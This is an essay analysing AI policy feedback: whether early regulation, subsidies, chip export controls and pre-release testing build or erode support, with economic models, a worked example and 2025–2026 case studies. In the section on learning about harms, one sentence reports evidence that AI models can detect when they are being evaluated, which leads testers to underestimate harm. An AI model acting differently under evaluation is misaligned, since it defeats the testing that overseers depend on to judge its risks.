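Critics of early regulation also believe that policies create their own defenders, but they see this as a danger. In *How Not to Embarrass the Future*, Dickinson and Frazier (2025) warn that a new statute changes business models and "spawns compliance regimes that develop their own constituencies". They are describing self-reinforcing feedback, though they do not use the term. If lawmakers misjudge the technology, the resulting law will also have defenders.

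One of their examples is a California rule on the flammability of furniture fabric. California's market is so large that the rule became in effect a national standard, and flame-retardant chemicals spread through American homes before people understood the harm to health. For AI, they point to bills that identify risky models by the computing power used to train them. Ordinary models soon need as much computing power as the most advanced ones did when the bill was drafted, so a rule meant for a few exceptional systems comes to cover many ordinary ones.

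Giving the job to an agency may not solve this. *Law Proofing the Future* (Dickinson, 2026) describes how procedural requirements and the risk of lawsuits discourage American agencies from updating their rules, a problem legal scholars call ossification. Dickinson prefers the common law, in which judges apply general principles such as negligence to new facts. Judges can adapt without predicting the technology, but they act only after someone has been harmed. Morris's conviction, for instance, did not fix the weaknesses his program had exposed.

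Incumbents may also write the rules. The R Street Institute reports Thierer's view that lawmakers who lack expertise turn to the leading AI firms for help, and that the resulting safeguards "double as moats" against competitors. Large companies can also spread the cost of compliance over more customers than small ones can. Dickinson cites a Mississippi law that requires social media platforms to verify users' ages. Bluesky, a small competitor to the major platforms, withdrew from the state, and Mastodon said it lacked the means to comply. For *How Do AI Companies "Fine-Tune" Policy?* (2024), Wei, Ezell and colleagues interviewed 17 experts about regulatory capture. They write that industry has already gained extensive influence over the American debate on general-purpose AI.

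The risk of capture is a serious objection to badly designed rules, but it does not clearly favour delay. Dickinson and Callander both rely on Olson's theory of interest groups. If AI firms are strong enough to write the rules now, waiting helps only if they become weaker or if officials learn enough to resist them, but Callander expects the firms to become stronger. The risk of capture is a more persuasive reason for simple rules that small companies can afford, or for no new rules at all.

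Thierer proposes that Congress impose a time-limited "learning period moratorium" on new AI regulation, while existing laws continue to apply. This would also be an early policy choice, and the precedents he cites show that such choices can last. Congress restricted taxes on internet access in 1998 and made the restriction permanent in 2016. A 2004 law that limited regulation of commercial human spaceflight does not expire until 2028. Critics of early rules can also see an advantage in moving first. In R Street Institute's *Testimony in Review*, which covers his appearance before a House subcommittee in September 2025, Thierer urges Congress to "act promptly" on a national framework.

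### When is waiting worthwhile?

The value of waiting depends on how people learn about harm. Acemoglu and Lensman (2024), in *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, model an economy in which each sector can switch from an old technology to a new one that improves faster. The new technology may have many harmful uses, and some sectors that adopt it will be unable to switch back. In this model, time alone provides information, because each year without a disaster is evidence that one is less likely.

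If μ is the current probability that a disaster will ever come, and λ is the rate at which it would arrive, μ falls at the rate λμ(1 − μ) while no disaster occurs. With invented figures, if μ starts at 20 per cent and λ is 0.1 a year, μ falls to about 8 per cent after ten years without a disaster. Society should therefore adopt the technology slowly at first and speed up as confidence grows. If the potential damage is large and grows with the technology's capabilities, faster progress can be a reason for slower adoption.

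This argument supports waiting to adopt AI, which is different from waiting to regulate it. Firms that do not bear all the losses from a disaster will adopt AI too quickly, so somebody has to restrain them. Acemoglu and Lensman favour taxes tailored to each sector. If those are impractical, they would prohibit the technology in the most dangerous sectors until the risk is low enough.

The conclusion changes if people can discover harms only by using the technology. Gans (2024), in *How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption*, calls the process in Acemoglu and Lensman's model "lab learning" and contrasts it with learning by doing. Suppose AI brings a benefit of 1 in each of two periods but has a 0.3 chance of being harmful, in which case it also does damage of 4 in each period. (These numbers are also invented.) Full adoption in the first period produces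 an average loss of 0.2 but reveals whether AI is harmful. If it is, society can stop using it. If it is not, which has a probability of 0.7, society gains 1 in the second period. Ignoring discounting, the expected total is 0.5, so adoption is better than a delay that would teach nobody anything. If adoption is irreversible, the average loss of 0.2 occurs in both periods and full adoption is a mistake.

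Callander accepts that most learning comes from use, but disputes that the technology's reversibility is fixed. A government that can withdraw AI today may be unable to do so once the industry has grown. Testing before release can reduce the need to learn from use. However, Bommasani and colleagues report evidence that AI models can often detect when they are being evaluated, which may lead testers to underestimate the harm.

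Koh and Sanguanmoo (2026), in *Technology Speed Limits*, allow for both kinds of learning. They find that a regulator who does not know how firms learn gets the best worst-case result from an adjustable speed limit, a cap on how far firms can scale up the technology in each period. The regulator revises the cap as information arrives and always has an incentive to follow through. But the model leaves out lobbying and assumes that a regulator who wants to enforce the cap can do so. Callander fears that governments will lose this ability.

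### A worked example

An example with invented numbers shows how these considerations interact. Suppose AI proves harmful with probability 0.2, and the harm causes a loss of 100 if AI is unregulated. A rule prevents all the harm but causes a loss of 10 if the government keeps it, or 2 if the government repeals it once AI proves harmless. Let *q* be the chance that the government can still pass a rule later, and *r* the chance that it can repeal an early rule that proves unnecessary.

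| | AI proves harmful (0.2) | AI proves harmless (0.8) |
|---|---|---|
| Wait | 10 if a rule passes (*q*), 100 if not | 0 |
| Act early | 10 | 2 if the rule is repealed (*r*), 10 if not |

Waiting has an expected cost of 0.2 × [10*q* + 100(1 − *q*)] = 20 − 18*q*. Acting early has an expected cost of 0.2 × 10 + 0.8 × [2*r* + 10(1 − *r*)] = 10 − 6.4*r*. Acting early therefore has the lower expected cost when *q* is below (10 + 6.4*r*)/18. This threshold is 0.56 if early rules are permanent (*r* = 0) and 0.91 if the government can always repeal them (*r* = 1).

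Entrenched industry power favours early action because it lowers *q*, while entrenched rules count against it because they lower *r*. Both *q* and *r* may be low in practice, since both victories and defeats tended to last in Freitas-Groff's close referendums. Silicon Continent's *Why is the AI Act so hard to kill?* gives a reason to expect a low *r* in the European Union, where officials with small budgets advance their careers by passing new rules.

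The example favours early action by assuming that an early rule works as well as a later one. If a rule written in ignorance prevented only half the harm and nobody could improve it, the loss from acting early would be 20 − 6.4*r*. With *r* at zero, waiting would be better whenever there was any chance of passing a good rule later. But the example also favours waiting by assuming that AI does no damage before the late rule arrives.

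### Sunset and review clauses

A sunset clause makes a law expire unless legislators renew it, which raises *r*. Suppose *q* is 0.7. Waiting costs 7.4 and a permanent early rule costs 10, so the government should wait. But an early rule that is certain to end if it proves needless costs only 3.6, so acting early is better.

But legislators must also renew the rule if AI proves harmful, and the industry can try to stop them. If it blocks renewal as often as it would have blocked a new law, the early rule costs 21.6 − 18*q*, which is always 1.6 more than waiting. In the example, a sunset clause is useful only if renewing a rule is easier than passing a new one. Policy feedback could make renewal easier, because by then the rule may have a trained agency and firms that have already paid to comply. But the agency and firms, the constituencies Dickinson and Frazier worry about, might defend a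 needless rule just as firmly.

A review clause requires officials to examine a rule's effects but leaves it in force unless legislators change it. Opponents cannot end the rule by blocking a vote, though legislators can ignore the findings. Dickinson and Frazier want the statute to specify in advance who conducts the review, what they measure and which results would trigger revision or repeal. They also suggest sunrise clauses, which delay a law from taking effect until, for example, an agency has the expertise to enforce it. Because the law has already passed, an industry that grows during the delay would have to get it repealed. The industry might instead try to deny the agency the money it needs to prepare.

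Dickinson and Frazier doubt that American legislators will often write such statutes. Lawmakers would have to pay for evaluations and admit mistakes, while voters tend to reward visible action.

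## Have early AI rules, subsidies and chip controls built lasting support?

Opponents have already tried to weaken or remove several early AI policies, and these attempts are a first test of feedback theory. Feedback has occurred if people who gained or lost from a policy organised because of it and then changed a later decision. It is hard to tell whether that decision would have been made anyway, because AI was improving quickly and the United States changed government in 2025.

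### The EU AI Act

The European Union's AI Act places its heaviest duties on "high-risk" systems, such as software that screens job applicants. A separate chapter covers general-purpose models, the kind behind chatbots. The European Parliament's timeline of the law, *AI Act* (2025), notes that legislators added this chapter to the Commission's 2021 proposal. The Act became law in 2024, with most of the high-risk duties due to apply from August 2026.

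In July 2025 the heads of more than 40 European companies, including Airbus and the AI developer Mistral, asked the Commission to pause the Act for two years. The Commission refused, but in November it proposed its own delay. Parliament and the member states approved a version of it in June 2026. Most duties for high-risk AI now apply from December 2027, and those for AI built into regulated products such as toys apply from August 2028.

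The companies that faced costs organised and got much of what they wanted, which looks like self-undermining feedback. But some delay was likely even without their lobbying, because the bodies writing the Act's technical standards were badly behind schedule and companies needed those standards to know how to comply.

Much of the law survived. Mills (2026) reports in *EU AI Act Gives Deployers 16-Month Compliance Reprieve* that the Commission's powers to enforce the rules on general-purpose models began in August 2026 as planned. The Commission can fine a developer up to 3 per cent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The revision also extended the Act by banning "nudifier" apps, which make sexual images of people without their consent. The legal scholar Vera Lúcia Raposo, who considers the Act excessive, complains in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem* (2026) that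 the changes were "more cosmetic than real" and that the EU had only gained time.

It is less clear that the Act has created its own defenders. More than a hundred civil-society organisations opposed the revision, but many of them had campaigned on digital rights for years before the Act existed. The law is more likely to have created defenders in the Commission's AI Office, which enforces the rules on general-purpose models, and in the firms that sell compliance services. The delay holds back those firms. Until the high-risk duties apply, few companies will have spent heavily on meeting them, so few will have a reason to insist that their competitors do the same.

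### State laws and federal preemption

In the United States, the states acted before Congress did. *How New Issues Become Polarized*, by Robin Jacobson, Daniel Schiff and Kaylyn Jackson Schiff, reports a survey of state legislators from late 2021 and early 2022, in which 65 per cent preferred to start regulating AI at once, with no significant difference between the parties. The parties agreed much less about how to do it. Among Democrats, 67 per cent supported formal government regulation, compared with 38 per cent of Republicans. Republicans were also about 31 percentage points less likely to support building up the government's own expertise in AI.

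In Illinois, bipartisan support for regulating AI in hiring weakened when a bill demanded more of employers. In 2019 both parties supported a law requiring employers to notify job applicants and get their consent before using AI to assess video interviews. Two years later, a group of Republicans voted against an amendment requiring some employers to report the race of applicants and hires. Jacobson, Schiff and Schiff suspect that the early agreement was partly a "pseudo-consensus". Democrats may have accepted weak rules as a first step towards stronger ones, while Republicans may have accepted them to prevent stronger ones.

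AI developers also did little lobbying in the states early on, and some older industries wanted regulation. In Idaho, software that helps judges decide whom to release before trial threatened the bail industry's business, and the industry helped write a law opening such software to public inspection. The law passed unanimously. Jacobson, Schiff and Schiff argue that bipartisanship narrowed as lobbying became better coordinated and AI became tied to issues that already divided the parties. Their evidence is weaker for this narrowing than for the earlier bipartisanship. Only about 2 per cent of the legislators they contacted took part, and their four case studies stop in 2022.

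The industry and its allies then sought preemption, meaning federal law that overrides state law. In May 2025 the House of Representatives passed a ten-year moratorium on enforcing state AI laws, but the Senate removed it by 99 votes to 1. Republican leaders tried again that November, as Quinlan (2025) reports in *GOP lawmakers try again to preempt state enforcement of AI laws*, but failed. President Trump then issued an executive order in December. According to Orrick's *5 Things to Know About Trump's AI Executive Order* (2025), he directed the Attorney General to challenge state laws in court and revived funding conditions that Congress had declined to enact. The law firm Morrison Foerster (2025) notes that the White House had delayed and revised the order after members of Congress, including Republicans, objected to a leaked draft.

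By June 2026, supporters of preemption were offering concessions. A draft bill from Republican Jay Obernolte and Democrat Lori Trahan would freeze state laws on AI development for three years but require twice-yearly audits of the leading AI companies. Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026) reports that trade unions and consumer advocates opposed the bill and that House Democrats rejected it within hours. Meanwhile, states continued to pass AI laws.

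Supporters of preemption had moved from a ten-year ban on state AI laws with no federal rules to a three-year freeze with audits, and resistance probably explains much of the change. It is doubtful that the state laws produced that resistance, since governors and state attorneys general defend their powers on most subjects and long-established groups also opposed preemption. One of these groups, the privacy organisation EPIC, has contested every federal move since December 2025, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI Laws* (2026).

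The effect of one state's law on another's is better evidence of feedback. In September 2025 California passed SB 53, which requires the developers of the most advanced models to publish their safety plans and report serious incidents. Anthropic had endorsed the bill. That December, New York's governor signed the RAISE Act with amendments that brought it close to California's law. Anthropic and OpenAI both said they supported it, while asking for a national standard. A company that already complies in California has reason to prefer the same rules elsewhere. Still, California's law largely required things that the biggest developers already did voluntarily, so they could support such rules without changing much.

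### Campaign money

The state laws also gave opponents a reason to organise, as federal regulation did for American business in Vogel's account of the 1970s. Leading the Future, a network of super PACs (funds that can spend unlimited amounts on elections but may not coordinate with candidates), started in August 2025 with about $100 million. It wants light regulation and a single national rulebook. Its largest donors include the investors Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. A rival network, Public First, has substantial backing from Anthropic and wants stronger safeguards. Campaign Legal Center's *The AI Industry's Influence Operation* (2026) reports that AI companies and their leading figures had given over $180 million to political groups by late September 2026.

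AI super PACs gained little from their spending in the November midterms. *AI super PACs' biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026) reports that they spent $79 million across 68 congressional seats and that most of the Republicans either side supported in the closest races lost. The most expensive contest was a Democratic primary in New York, where Leading the Future spent more than $8.1 million against Alex Bores, a co-author of the RAISE Act, and Public First spent about $15 million supporting him. Bores lost, but the winner, Micah Lasher, had also campaigned on AI safety.

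These results are a poor measure of how much influence the money can have, because it was a bad year for Republicans generally and AI was rarely the main issue. The networks also avoided close races. Bot Mutiny's *Leading the Future AI Super PAC* (2026), summarising an analysis by The Intercept, reports that 5 per cent of direct spending went to contested general-election races.

Callander's warning about cryptocurrency's election spending now looks less well supported. *How crypto and AI lost the midterms* (White, 2026) found that candidates backed by the main crypto super PAC won all 74 races in which they were the favourites but only 10 of 18 competitive ones. The PAC and its allies spent $64 million opposing Sherrod Brown's Senate bid in Ohio, but he won. White thinks much of the industry's influence came from legislators' fear of its money, which a public defeat should reduce. But money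 can still buy access to the many legislators in safe seats, and election results do not measure that access.

Democrats will control both houses of Congress from January 2027. *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy* (2026) suggests this could produce a federal standard, though not an end to the variety of state laws.

### Chip factories and data centres

The CHIPS and Science Act of 2022 provided $39 billion in grants and a 25 per cent tax credit for American semiconductor manufacturing. It passed with Republican votes, but in March 2025 Trump called it a "horrible, horrible thing" and urged Congress to get rid of it. Congress instead raised the credit to 35 per cent that July, in the same budget law that cut back the Inflation Reduction Act. In August the administration converted Intel's remaining grants into shares, which gave the government about a tenth of the company. The administration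 also took back billions of dollars meant for a semiconductor research centre.

Support for factories therefore survived in a different form, while support for research did much worse. The chip companies had lobbied for the larger credit, and many had started building. Before leaving office, the Biden administration had also signed contracts for most of the grant money, which made the grants legally awkward to cancel. This fits self-reinforcing feedback and lock-in, but rivalry with China is an equally plausible explanation. Both parties had wanted more chips made at home before the Act existed, and Trump objected mainly to the use of grants, since he preferred tariffs.

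The opposite has happened to tax breaks for data centres, which supply the computing power for AI. Between 38 and 40 states exempt data-centre equipment from sales tax, according to *Data Centers To Lose Out on Tax Breaks* (Robinson, 2026). Companies noticed these exemptions but voters at first mostly did not, as with the benefits of Mettler's submerged state. Then AI companies began building on a far larger scale. Ohio had forecast that its exemption would cost $136 million in the 2025 fiscal year, but the cost in 2025 was nearly $1.6 billion, according to *Ohio suspends tax break for data centers* (Seattle DJC, 2026). An exemption has no budget limit, so its cost rises with construction, and a cost this large is likely to attract news coverage.

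Ohio suspended its exemption. Arizona has frozen its own through 2029. *Data centers dominated 2026 session* (Priest, 2026) reports that the freeze followed public pushback against proposed projects. Pennsylvania's legislature voted in June to repeal a tax break that was only five years old. In Texas, where the exemption costs more than $1 billion a year, Republican state senators began to back away from their earlier support.

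Voters were even harsher. *Map shows how data center measures fared across 10 states* (Trapnell, 2026) counts 41 local ballot measures in November, all but one of which went against data centres. Twenty-one were in Ohio, where a bipartisan movement called Conserve Ohio backed restrictions in ten cities and villages and won in all of them, according to *Data Centers Were on the Ballot Across the US, and They Lost* (Ruddock, 2026). Leading the Future's affiliate Build American AI had campaigned heavily in the state.

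The building boom probably created the opposition to data centres, and the tax breaks gave opponents something easy to criticise. Residents mostly complain about electricity bills, water, noise and land, and they would have had those complaints about unsubsidised buildings too. But the subsidies added another grievance. An organiser in El Paso told Ruddock that rural Texans saw officials closing schools while "giving billions to data centers". The repeals are a more direct response to the tax breaks than the local bans are, because legislators were reacting to what the tax breaks cost.

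Developers want to keep the exemptions, as do construction unions, which want the work, and some local governments, which depend on the property taxes. *Torrent of states repeal data center tax exemptions* (Collins, 2026) reports that losing them could raise the cost of new projects by more than 7 per cent. These groups have done best in Virginia, which has the country's largest concentration of data centres. A dispute over the exemption held up the state's budget in June 2026. The legislature eventually taxed data centres' electricity use but kept the billion-dollar incentive (Taylor, 2026, *Virginia Approves First Data Center Power Tax but Keeps Billion-Dollar Incentive*). Virginia's industry was established long before the AI boom, which fits Pierson's point that a policy becomes harder to reverse as people make commitments that depend on it. But a finished data centre employs few people,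 so in most places the industry has far fewer voters on its side than a car factory would.

### Export controls on AI chips

Since October 2022 the United States has restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China. Nvidia, the leading designer of those chips, loses sales under the controls and has lobbied against them. National-security officials, members of both parties in Congress and Anthropic defend the controls.

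US chip controls were both loosened and tightened after 2024. In its last days the Biden administration issued the "AI diffusion rule", which sorted countries into tiers and capped chip exports to most of them. In May 2025, before companies had to comply, the Trump administration announced the rule's withdrawal. Jenner & Block's *What's Next for the AI Diffusion Rule* describes the form of the promised replacement as still unknown, with options ranging from stricter worldwide licensing to controls aimed at smuggling routes. The administration also blocked sales to China of the H20, a chip Nvidia had designed to comply with earlier limits, then allowed them again in return for 15 per cent of the revenue. In December 2025 Trump said he would allow sales of the more powerful H200 for a 25 per cent share. Controls tightened again in November 2026, when a new rule began to require licences for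 advanced chips in data centres that supply significant computing power to Chinese companies. Chinese developers had been using such centres abroad to get around the ban on importing the chips.

Nvidia probably helped to loosen the chip controls in 2025, since its chief executive, Jensen Huang, had argued the case to Trump in person. The controls gave the company a strong reason to use its influence, though they were not the source of it. Revenue-sharing also gives the government a small financial interest in further sales. Microsoft, however, supported a 2025 bill that would have made chipmakers serve American customers before Chinese ones, which would have benefited it as a large buyer of scarce chips. Congress left the proposal out of that year's defence bill, so the chip buyers who might support such controls have yet to win much.

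The remote access rule shows another way one policy can lead to more. The export ban encouraged Chinese companies to rent chips abroad, and officials then extended the controls to cover renting. This process requires only an agency that watches how companies respond and is willing to close the gaps, not a lobby. But the diffusion rule's fate suggests that the process does little to protect any particular measure. Presidents can change export rules without a vote in Congress, and nobody had a reason to adapt to the diffusion rule because it never took effect.

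### Testing models before release

The Biden administration created the US AI Safety Institute in 2023 to test advanced models and develop ways to measure their risks. The Trump administration kept the institute but renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation in 2025 and shifted its emphasis from safety towards competitiveness and national security.

A year later the administration wanted more access to models. An executive order of June 2026 responded to the cybersecurity risks of the most advanced models by asking companies to show them to the government voluntarily before release. The arrangement soon looked less voluntary. The Brennan Center (2026) describes a "chaotic" federal ban on foreigners using Anthropic's new Claude Fable 5. Stratfor's *From Laissez-Faire to Licensing* (2026) reports that OpenAI confirmed on June 26 that, under government pressure, it would at first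 release GPT-5.6 only to a limited number of vetted organisations.

The administration reportedly completed the framework in August but did not publish it. The Center for American Progress, a think tank, argues in *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (2026) that companies have no real choice about taking part. An October analysis in Lawfare also calls the result licensing in practice.

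One possible feedback effect is that a small testing body made later control easier by giving the government people who knew how to examine a model. Its survival under a president hostile to AI regulation is consistent with this. But the order followed a jump in model capabilities, and an administration without such a body would probably have demanded access too, though less competently. Neither the body nor the framework has the clear legal authority that Callander recommends for an AI agency, and a future president could end the arrangement as easily as this one began it. *Lawmakers propose AI framework that would preempt state laws for 3 years* (Kelley, 2026) reports that the Obernolte–Trahan draft would write existing programmes into law, which would make some federal AI work harder to end.

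### Which policies have strengthened their support?

| Policy | Feedback so far | Main rival explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Support for chip factories | Self-reinforcing | Rivalry with China |
| Data-centre tax breaks | Self-undermining in most contested states, self-reinforcing in Virginia | Dislike of data centres themselves |
| EU high-risk duties | Self-undermining | Late technical standards |
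| EU rules on general-purpose models | Too early to tell | |
| State AI laws | Too early to tell | States' general defence of their powers |
| Chip export controls | Too early to tell | Changing relations with China |
| US pre-release testing | Too early to tell | New cyber capabilities |

The classification of the data-centre tax breaks is the firmest, because legislators in several states reversed the policy after its costs had grown. The classification of chip-factory support is weaker, since a Congress worried about China might have raised the tax credit whatever the companies had built. State AI laws are the hardest to classify because they have given the largest developers a reason to want uniform rules but have also helped provoke a well-funded campaign against state regulation. A federal standard could satisfy both those developers and the campaign, and its content would show which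 effect had mattered more.
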